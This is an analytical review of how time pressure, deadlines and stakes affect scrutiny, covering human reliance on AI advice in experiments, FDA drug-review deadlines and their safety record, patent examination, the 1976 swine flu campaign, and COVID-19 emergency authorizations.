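Giving people more time does not always undo the effect of seeing an AI's answer early. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them untrustworthy, and write an essay explaining their decision. They could use a chatbot during the first third of the session, throughout it, during the last third, or not at all. Essays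 earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources.

| Chatbot access | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did better than the other groups when they had ten minutes and worse when they had 30, although the differences between individual groups in the longer session could be due to chance. The effect of the extra 20 minutes was clearer. It added three to four points for people who began alone, but only about one point for people who began with the chatbot, who used the time to come up with hardly any more arguments that the chatbot had not already given them. In the longer session, people who had the chatbot throughout were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34%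 correct) than people without it (44%).

The result suggests that a reviewer who starts with an AI's summary may benefit little from a longer deadline. It may not fully apply to reviewers, though, because these participants were building a case rather than checking one.

### When less time means less reliance

Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time for their first answer had no consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as finding that people relied less on automation when time was short. They also cite a study of shoppers' price judgements in which time pressure did not affect *anchoring*, the pull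 of the first number people see.

The order of events could explain much of this disagreement. In the drift-diffusion model, a person who stops early will tend to end up near the starting point. That point is close to the AI's answer if the AI's advice comes first, but close to people's own answer if they have already made up their minds, in which case hurrying them leaves less time for the AI's advice to change their minds. The pathologists also gave their own estimates first, but they did so two weeks earlier, and they saw the AI's figure from the start when they estimated again. Order can't explain everything, because overreliance still rose slightly in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment when people answered first. Perhaps time pressure made their first answers worse, so they had less reason to defend them.

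The time it takes to verify advice probably matters too. If a reviewer can check a claim in five seconds, a one-minute limit changes little. If a proper check takes as long as doing the work from scratch, a reviewer without that time has to accept or reject the proposal without one. Reviewers of large code changes and drug applications are usually in this position, which makes their task more like the alien puzzles than a quick visual check.

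Skill affects how much a person can gain from checking. An experienced pathologist may spot a bad estimate within ten seconds. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will gain little from another hour of checking, and may do best by following the AI if it is accurate.

Time pressure can even improve decisions. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports an experiment in which people searched for targets with an automated aid in a drone-flying simulation. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which helped when it was highly reliable and hurt when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller in 2009. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least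 as well as the aid.

Greater reliance can prevent false rejections by people who distrust a good adviser, but it can also cause false approvals by people who trust a bad one. A rise in reliance is therefore not enough to show that scrutiny has eroded in a harmful way.

### High stakes without a time limit

People may be more careful when a decision is important, even if urgency makes them careless. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) at first found some support for this. The final sample of 85 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's opinion. Some had fixed pay, while others could lose money for wrong answers. In the high-stakes part, where each error took $0.80 from a potential $2 bonus, those who could lose money switched to the AI's answer when it was right more often than those on fixed pay. In the low-stakes part, where an error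 cost $0.10, they resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. Overall accuracy was 48% to 49% in both payment groups, no better than guessing.

A revised version with 302 participants found that money had only small and mixed effects. People who could lose money took 40% longer over their first judgement and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their results barely changed. A 30-second time limit made people worse at accepting good advice and at resisting bad advice. One participant said of the timed cases, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went ..."

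People without a time limit averaged 30 seconds, so a typical person could have worked at that pace and still finished within the limit. People with the limit averaged 20 seconds. Most had time left over, so some of the damage seems to have come from feeling rushed.

Another paper called *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes can make people both slower and less discerning. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the potential bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and the potential bonus was £4.50, but earning all of it required 90% accuracy. Neither group had a time limit. The high-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses with AI help but adopted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

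Extra thinking time also helped the high-stakes group less. When people in the low-stakes group had originally been right and the AI was wrong, taking one standard deviation longer to decide roughly tripled the odds that they would keep their own answer. In the high-stakes group, the same extra time made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that unsure participants may have deferred to the AI to share the responsibility. The sample was small, though, and both groups gave the diagnoses the same median rating for importance, so the life-threatening disease may not have felt more serious than the mild one.

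### A time limit is not a cost of delay

None of these experiments varied the cost of delay. Most varied the time available and a few varied the participant's penalty for a mistake, but neither is a good substitute.

Under a time limit, a reviewer loses nothing by taking longer until the time runs out, so the best plan is to use nearly all of it. A reviewer who faces a cost of delay can usually take another week, but the wait harms patients or users, so it may be best to stop long before anybody demands an answer.

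Experiments on stakes may even push people in the opposite direction. In the sequential test, if either kind of wrong answer costs 100 times as much as waiting for one more patient's result, the best policy is to stop at a lead of four. Doubling the cost of a mistake raises that lead to six, doubling the cost of delay lowers it to two, and doubling both leaves it at four. An epidemic raises both costs, whereas a larger penalty for errors raises only the cost of a mistake, which gives people a reason to slow down.

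Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to separating the feeling of urgency from its cause. Every participant had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, so a slow answer left less time for other patients whether or not the screen showed clocks. The clocks made this harder to ignore, but participants could keep working after the 60-second timer for each puzzle turned red and ran into negative numbers. People who saw the AI's advice first spent 41 seconds on each puzzle with the clocks and 76 without them.

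Countdowns may not represent ordinary time pressure well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel rushed because they have many cases, not because each case has a ten-second limit. People who approve one request after another from an AI agent are in a similar position.

A better experiment would let reviewers take as long as they liked while a payment to charity shrank every minute, and would vary how quickly it shrank. Researchers could then fit the drift-diffusion model to test whether a higher cost of delay lowers the threshold or moves the starting point towards approval. A lower threshold may be the right response, but a shifted starting point would mean that reviewers were treating urgency as evidence.

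## What review deadlines do to approval decisions

In 1992, Congress put the FDA under time pressure by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. For two decades, critics had complained that the agency was too slow, even with drugs it went on to approve. The act was a compromise in which drug companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency would decide sooner.

According to Carpenter and colleagues, the review period starts when a company submits its application. The Act gave the FDA six months for *priority* drugs, which either have no satisfactory alternative or promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. A 1997 law cut the 12 months to 10. The agency had to review nine in ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid its staff. That penalty makes the date a *review deadline*. Either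 an approval or a rejection meets it. Once the date has passed, the agency has less reason to hurry, because a late decision doesn't count towards its goal.

Before the Act, officials such as Henry Miller's supervisor had more to fear from looking hasty than from delay. The Act made lateness visible the day after the deadline. The harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear. A manager who faces a certain penalty now for being late, but only possible embarrassment later for being hasty, has a good reason to finish on time.

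### Approvals in the last two months

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the *hazard* of approval, the chance that a drug still under review gets approved that month. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, they report that the hazard was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight, it had fallen nearly twelvefold.

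The eightfold figure may not mean quite what it seems to, though approvals moved towards the deadline either way. In the paper's results for priority drugs, each month's ratio after the Act is one divided by the same month's ratio before it (in month six, 17.479 and 0.057). This suggests that the ratios compare the same month before and after the Act. If so, approval became about 17 times as likely in month six and about twice as likely in month four, and the eightfold figure is the first change divided by the second.

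Approvals of standard drugs are even better evidence that the deadline caused this. They peaked in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Nothing obvious about the drugs themselves would have moved the peak by two months.

To find out whether the timing affected safety, the researchers studied 337 drugs from the years after the Act and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved earlier or later. The intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors.

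| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Among the 247 drugs approved since 1996, those approved just before a deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts.

These are odds ratios, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of other drugs get a new boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies about 27% for drugs approved near the deadline, or 2.7 times as many. The paper describes 3.27 as a ratio of probabilities, which overstates the effect somewhat. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of probabilities when events are rare. If 2% of other drugs are withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 implies about 12% for drugs approved near the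 deadline.

The wide intervals are a bigger problem, because the data fit a modest rise in withdrawals about as well as an enormous one. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications and rushed to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to get an advisory committee review than drugs reviewed without them. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the deadline seemed the least likely to get one, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The researchers did not directly test whether hurried labelling caused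 the later safety problems.

If they are right, many of these false approvals were only partly false. The FDA approves a drug at particular doses, for particular patients, with particular warnings. A useful drug can hurt people because its label allows too high a dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction. With another month, reviewers might have included a boxed warning at approval instead of adding it three years later.

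The people hurt would include the patients the deadlines were supposed to help. After years of campaigning for faster access, one AIDS activist said "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs had reached the market without rigorous evidence that they worked. The activist was talking about faster approval in general. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

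### The dispute over faster reviews

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had reported a similar pattern in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged that result in a letter to the journal, which also published a correction to the paper. The 2012 paper covers a longer period and tests the result in more ways. Its estimates vary with the statistical model, but no check found that drugs approved near a deadline were significantly safer.

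Nardinelli and Lanthier returned to the question with Schick, Miller and other FDA staff in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). They looked for signs during the review that a drug would later receive a boxed warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. Priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning were more likely to have these problems, but other easily quantified information generally did not predict them. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to avoid these problems with the data they currently get. If so, another month of review would achieve little. But easily quantified information leaves out a lot, including how thoroughly the reviewers debated the label.

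A separate group of researchers also found the deadline pattern. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety announcement. These events were significantly more common among drugs approved near a deadline. However, they were less common among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, so a short review was not in itself a bad sign. The drugs overlap with those in the 2012 paper, so this is a partial replication.

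Other economists asked whether the speed-up was worth it overall. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee laws saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no link between shorter reviews and serious adverse reactions after accounting for other differences between drugs, but *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) did find one.

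Philipson and colleagues and Carpenter and colleagues could both be right, because faster reviews could prevent many more deaths than they cause even if the drugs approved in the final weeks before a deadline had avoidable problems. The fees also paid for more staff at the FDA's drug centre, which grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra staff, rather than the deadlines, therefore probably saved some of the lives. If so, the FDA could keep much of the benefit while allowing more time for the last few decisions.

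### Do hard cases simply take longer?

Suppose reviewers are equally careful with every drug but need longer for the difficult ones. They would approve the easy drugs early and still be reviewing the difficult ones when the deadline arrived. Drugs approved at the deadline would then have worse safety records even if nobody had rushed. Downing and colleagues' finding about short reviews fits this explanation.

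Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule it out by accounting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. But these factors don't measure how much trouble the reviewers had with the application. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and got similar results. But before 1992, a difficult application could stay open for years, so drugs approved in month 12 may have been fairly easy cases, whereas the deadline would have moved harder cases into that month.

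A better test would use a deadline unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at approvals before the end of the year and before holidays. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December, but the actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before Lunar New Year. No regulator in the study had a formal year-end target that would explain the December increase, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

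Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same diseases in other months of the same year. They had even more in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets and had not been under review for unusually long, so regulators did not seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications either, because drugs whose formal deadlines fell in December were no worse than others.

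This is the clearest evidence of eroded scrutiny in drug review. Waiting harms patients no more in December than in October, so the harm from delay cannot justify a looser check in December. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are too cautious in general, faster approvals might still help patients on balance, but loosening the standard all year would make more sense.

The American estimate, however, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with the full set of controls, although the European one is clearly significant. Reports of adverse effects also depend on how many people take a drug and who reports problems. The American results remain after adjusting for use, but the paper's estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year is much weaker, because it assumes that a more careful review would have prevented every extra reported death.

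It is also odd that hurried regulators approve more drugs, since a rejection would complete a review too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, and nobody can count the injuries it prevented. Regulators may also make more hasty rejections in December, but the researchers could not tell because they did not have rejection dates. Carpenter and colleagues also left rejected drugs out of their study, so neither paper can show whether deadlines increase false rejections.

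### Fewer hours per application

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners at the US patent office as they were promoted. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion reduces the time they get per application. Over a whole career, that time falls by nearly half. After a promotion, the same examiner searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents were worse than average.

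Hard cases are a less convincing explanation here, because a promotion does not make an examiner's next application harder. Growing experience could make examiners more generous, but the timing of the changes suggests that the cut in hours is the cause. Frakes and Wasserman estimated in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) that giving examiners more time would save more in later legal costs than it would add to the office's budget.

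Patent law helps explain why less time leads to more grants. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it, and finding that reason takes work. Drug law instead requires the company to show that its drug is safe and effective, so in principle an FDA reviewer who runs out of time should say no. A volunteer reviewing an AI-written patch that passes all its tests is often in the patent examiner's position, because approving the patch takes one click and rejecting it requires finding out what is wrong with it.

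Urgency can also shift the burden of proof without any change in the rules. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching because rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Its managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the investigating commission that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA would normally have wanted proof that it was safe. The engineers did not have enough data to prove either.

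Schedule pressure was only one cause of the decision to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), gives more weight to the years in which NASA had come to regard damage to the seals as normal. Those years also made it harder for the engineers to argue against launching, since every earlier flight that had landed safely looked like evidence that they were wrong.

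### Drug reviews in one or two months

The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme set a much tighter limit than the 1992 Act. At its launch in June 2025, the FDA said that vouchers would cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. That comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because the FDA's ordinary goals ranged from 6 to 12 months, according to *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025), and a drug important enough for a voucher might well have qualified for one of the shorter ones.

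Part of the time saving was supposed to come from starting earlier. Companies had to submit the manufacturing details and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. A team of experts would read the material in advance and then meet for a day, as hospital doctors do to discuss cancer patients. If rushed labels explain the safety problems that Carpenter and colleagues found, an early draft could help prevent those problems. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the aim was to reduce inefficiency, and his deputy Sara Brenner promised to do so "without cutting any corners on safety or scientific evaluation".

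The FDA could extend a review if the data were incomplete or the results ambiguous. In a fact sheet, the agency calls every stage of the timeline a flexible target. Formally, the timeline was not a review deadline, because there was no set penalty for missing it.

*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with seven current or recently departed staff. For more than 30 years, the FDA has normally spent 60 days checking that applications aren't missing essential information. Eli Lilly wanted this check done in one week for its new obesity pill, and the company and the agency settled on two. One person involved said that important data about the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing. When reviewers objected, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

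Shortening the 60-day check saves time, but going ahead with gaps in the application lowers the standard of evidence. It also shifts the burden of proof, because reviewers have to show that the gaps matter when the company no longer has to show that its file is complete. The FDA later approved the pill, but that doesn't settle whether the missing data mattered, and Lilly's account may differ. A health department spokesman declined to discuss the review but said that FDA staff can "adjust timelines as needed".

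Some also objected to who made the decisions. Staff told Perrone that senior officials voted on approvals and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. The FDA's fact sheet says that the decision stays with the centre that normally handles the product. According to Perrone's sources, the head of the drug centre and Brenner both declined to sign approvals under the programme because of doubts about its legality.

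The workload made a short review even harder. The FDA had planned to include no more than five drugs, but Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reported 18 vouchers by January. The drug centre had lost a fifth of its staff over the previous year. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told Perrone that the agency did not have the resources for its usual detailed review in one or two months. Peter Stein, the former head of the new drugs office, said at the conference covered by RAPS that a review of some months is not unreasonable for a drug that takes 7 to 12 years to develop. Richard Pazdur had spoken of feeling more urgency after his wife's death, but Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026) quotes him calling the emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and saying that the FDA should aim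 for efficiency.

A voucher also didn't always mean that patients were losing a lot by waiting. The criteria on the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page include public health crises and large unmet medical needs, but also affordability and moving drug manufacturing to the United States. Perrone reports that the White House repeatedly paired vouchers with companies' promises to cut prices. Neither lower prices nor domestic manufacturing is a good reason to spend less time checking whether a particular drug is safe, even though cheaper drugs may help more people and domestic factories may prevent shortages.

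Some evidence suggests that the checks survived. The FDA delayed several of the reviews, including those of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield and a blood-disorder drug called bitopertin, according to another RAPS report. Safety concerns were part of the reason, and one patient taking a drug under review had died. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, told Reuters that the agency's willingness to hold back was "a very good sign". She was less positive about the whole programme, which Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, quotes her calling "the worst of both worlds", with a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little practical benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews.

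Lawrence Liberti, who studies drug regulation at the University of Southern California, said at the same conference as Stein that the programme and the FDA's other fast routes do shorten reviews. Several drugs with vouchers reached patients at least eight months sooner than they would have otherwise. If those drugs work as well as expected, the earlier access is a large benefit. The critics have not shown that any of the approvals was a mistake.

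In November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. According to Kuntz, one source said the agency had told companies that they could still apply for vouchers but that their applications would not advance. The health department disputes the report and says the FDA is using feedback from a June public hearing to refine the pilot. Career scientists are again overseeing the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme.

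There are very few data on outcomes so far. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs that had vouchers, the first in December 2025. McGovern adds that the two most recent approvals did not go through the programme's special council, and that one of them, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as a promising cancer drug usually does. If the 12 have safety problems at the same rate as the drugs Downing and colleagues followed, about four will have one over the next 12 years. Even twice that rate would be hard to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

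A good record would also be hard to interpret. According to Perrone's sources, FDA staff nominated some of the early drugs because they would be quick to review. Some of the approvals were for new doses or wider uses of drugs already on the market. Those products could prove safe even if a two-month review would miss serious problems in an unfamiliar drug.

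## Emergency decisions made on weak evidence

A drug reviewer with a deadline at least knows what evidence the law requires. In an emergency, officials often must decide how much evidence to require while also deciding whether to act, and a small group near the top of government may make both decisions.

### How groups decide under threat

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used the word *groupthink* for what happens when members of a group suppress criticism to agree. He studied American policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and compared them with two successes. In the failures, members kept their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and considered few alternatives. Janis blamed close-knit groups, isolation from outsiders, leaders who pushed a favourite option and the lack of a methodical procedure. He later added stress from an outside threat.

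Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that the threat itself is the main reason people take in less information and hand control to fewer, more senior people. They then fall back on what they know best, which works if the danger resembles earlier ones. A group that blames an outside enemy and expects to win rallies behind its leader and plays down dissent. But if members blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the leader's authority weakens and dissent grows.

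Researchers have not tested either theory thoroughly. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counts fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found adequate tests of only a few of the theory's 24 variables. Staw and colleagues relied on earlier research, including experiments from the 1940s and 1950s. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that scholars often cite the threat theory but still need to work out which threats make people rigid.

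Existing tests suggest that the leader matters more than time pressure. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes two reanalyses of Janis's cases in which neither close-knit groups nor pressures such as a shortage of time predicted groupthink. In one of them, the best predictors were isolation, like-minded members and a leader who promoted one option. Laboratory experiments mostly support the finding about leaders. In one, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, even though members privately agreed with it less. The evidence about threat is more mixed. When experimenters threatened to show training classes a video of any poor performance, close-knit groups made bad decisions, but so did loosely knit groups under little threat.

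A group can decide well even in a severe crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed on a military response, then carefully compared the options before choosing a naval blockade. Urgency may do much of its damage indirectly, by letting one person decide which options the others see and how long they have to choose.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

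In early 1976 that person was David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC). A flu virus related to the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918 had infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one of them died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. By March, nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

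*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. Sencer's expert panel met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but did not discuss these numbers. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question.

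Three days later Sencer finished a memo that called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, and they needed a decision within about two weeks to secure enough of them. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, and injections would not start for months, but Sencer combined the two in a single decision. He did so because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

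Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the proposal moved up through the government, though nobody had found any new evidence. In his memo, Sencer called the panel's 2% to 20% "a strong possibility". On 15 March, David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had asked for the probability and been told it was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero, and he thought that was enough reason to act because voters would not forgive a government that had known of the risk and done nothing.

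On 24 March, President Ford asked a room of experts for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, waited in the Oval Office in case anyone had private doubts, then announced the programme that afternoon. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was clearly real. Alexander was not invited. One person who had advised Ford two days earlier called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president refused.

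Some of this looks like groupthink, especially the silence in front of the president, although Sencer's panel met in public. Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on seven or eight personal agendas that happened to coincide, such as a wish to promote preventive medicine. They found no evidence that party politics drove the decision.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection in under 11 weeks, but the pandemic never came. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's immunization programme, searched the medical literature and found earlier cases after flu vaccination, so a similar search in March might have found them too. The CDC's data suggested that the vaccine made the disorder 11 times as likely. The risk was still only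 about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million, or about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

Twenty deaths are not enough to show that the original decision was wrong. Suppose that, in a pandemic, waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating would have led to 5,000 more deaths. Waiting would then have been better only if the chance of a pandemic was below about 0.4% (20 divided by 5,000). In March, even the panel's lowest estimates were mostly well above that. By October, nearly eight months had passed without another outbreak, and the chance could have been above or below 0.4%. Officials were still telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. This was as true as it had been in March, so it gave him no reason to change course.

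This is why Neustadt and Fineberg think the missing review points mattered so much. Officials did take stock in June and July, but they had little to check because they had never written down the assumptions behind the plan. *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg's closing chapter, recommends separating decisions that have different deadlines and agreeing beforehand what evidence would change the plan. For example, Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once and started injections only after a second outbreak of a given size.

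Thirty years later, Sencer defended the campaign in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar argue that the benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome if the virus had spread, and that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They also say that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, although Sencer's memo gave its death toll among the opening facts. Their argument is a good one for making the vaccine in March, but a weaker one for starting injections in October without a new estimate of the risk.

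### "May be effective"

American law now has a specific procedure for emergencies, the emergency use authorization. It covers approved products put to a new purpose as well as unapproved ones, and its legal test differs from the one for approval:

| | Emergency use authorization | Approval of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | It is reasonable to believe that it "may be effective" | There is substantial evidence that it is effective |
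| What counts as evidence? | Everything available, including controlled trials if there are any | Adequate and well-controlled studies, typically at least two |
| Is it worth the risk? | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | The company has shown that it is safe for its intended use |

The low standard can be sensible. Suppose a drug would save two in every 100 patients if it works and kill one in every 1,000 if it doesn't. It is better to use the drug if it has more than about a 5% chance of working.

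However, the comparison of benefits and risks leaves out the value of testing a drug first. In the earlier outbreak example, a drug with a 30% chance of working would meet the standard because using it at once saves 90 lives on average, even though running a ten-week trial first saves 207. The FDA may ask for more than the minimum, as it did when it required large randomized trials before authorizing COVID-19 vaccines.

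### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020, BARDA, the health department's agency for emergency medicines, asked the FDA to authorize it and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19, and the FDA agreed the same day.

When the FDA revoked its emergency authorization of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in June, it described the evidence it had in March (FDA, 2020). No large randomized trial had reported results. The agency had laboratory studies showing that the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a nonrandomized French study of 20 patients. The French patients had less virus after six days, and FDA staff thought it reasonable to expect that less virus would mean better health.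 China and Korea already recommended the drugs.

The FDA was also under pressure from President Donald Trump, who had promoted the drugs at a press briefing on 19 March. The authorization brought accusations that the agency had given in to him, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA at the time, later objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The agency says it tested samples of those doses, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

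A more important check came seven weeks late. The laboratory studies measured how much drug had to be in the fluid around the cells to stop the virus. Researchers had argued that patients could reach that level because the drug reaches high concentrations in the lungs. But most of the drug there is inside cells or bound to tissue, and only the free drug should be compared with the laboratory figure. When FDA pharmacologists redid the comparison in May, they found that the authorized doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to act against the virus, and that a large enough dose would be toxic. They said the drugs might still help by affecting the immune system. The check used studies that the FDA already had in March, so it could have been done then despite the shortage of patient data.

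Patient data soon also suggested that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In a randomized trial of 150 patients, those on the drug took a median of eight days to clear the virus and the others took seven. In early June, the British RECOVERY trial reported that 25.7% of patients given the drug had died, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

Doctors had learned almost nothing from the authorization itself. Hospitals were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, though hospitals may never have used many of them, and it had received reports on 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of those patients had died, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or had no effect.

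It is also unclear how much harm the authorization did. The FDA found 109 reports of serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients on these drugs, 25 of them fatal. Most of the 109 patients were also taking azithromycin, an antibiotic that can affect heart rhythm. Only five of the 385 reports the agency reviewed mentioned drugs supplied under the authorization. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine without it, and many did.

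### Convalescent plasma

People who recover from COVID-19 have antibodies in their blood plasma, and doctors hoped that transfusing it would help other patients fight the virus. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* describes how the Mayo Clinic began a national programme to supply plasma in April 2020, while researchers were still setting up randomized trials. The organisers planned for 5,000 patients. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 105,717 eventually enrolled.

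The programme had no control group, so researchers compared patients who happened to receive plasma with high, medium or low levels of antibodies. They reasoned that if plasma worked, more antibodies should help more. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* reports that 3,082 patients were suitable for this comparison. In the Mayo Clinic's early figures, 8.9% of the high-antibody group died within seven days, compared with 13.7% of the low-antibody group.

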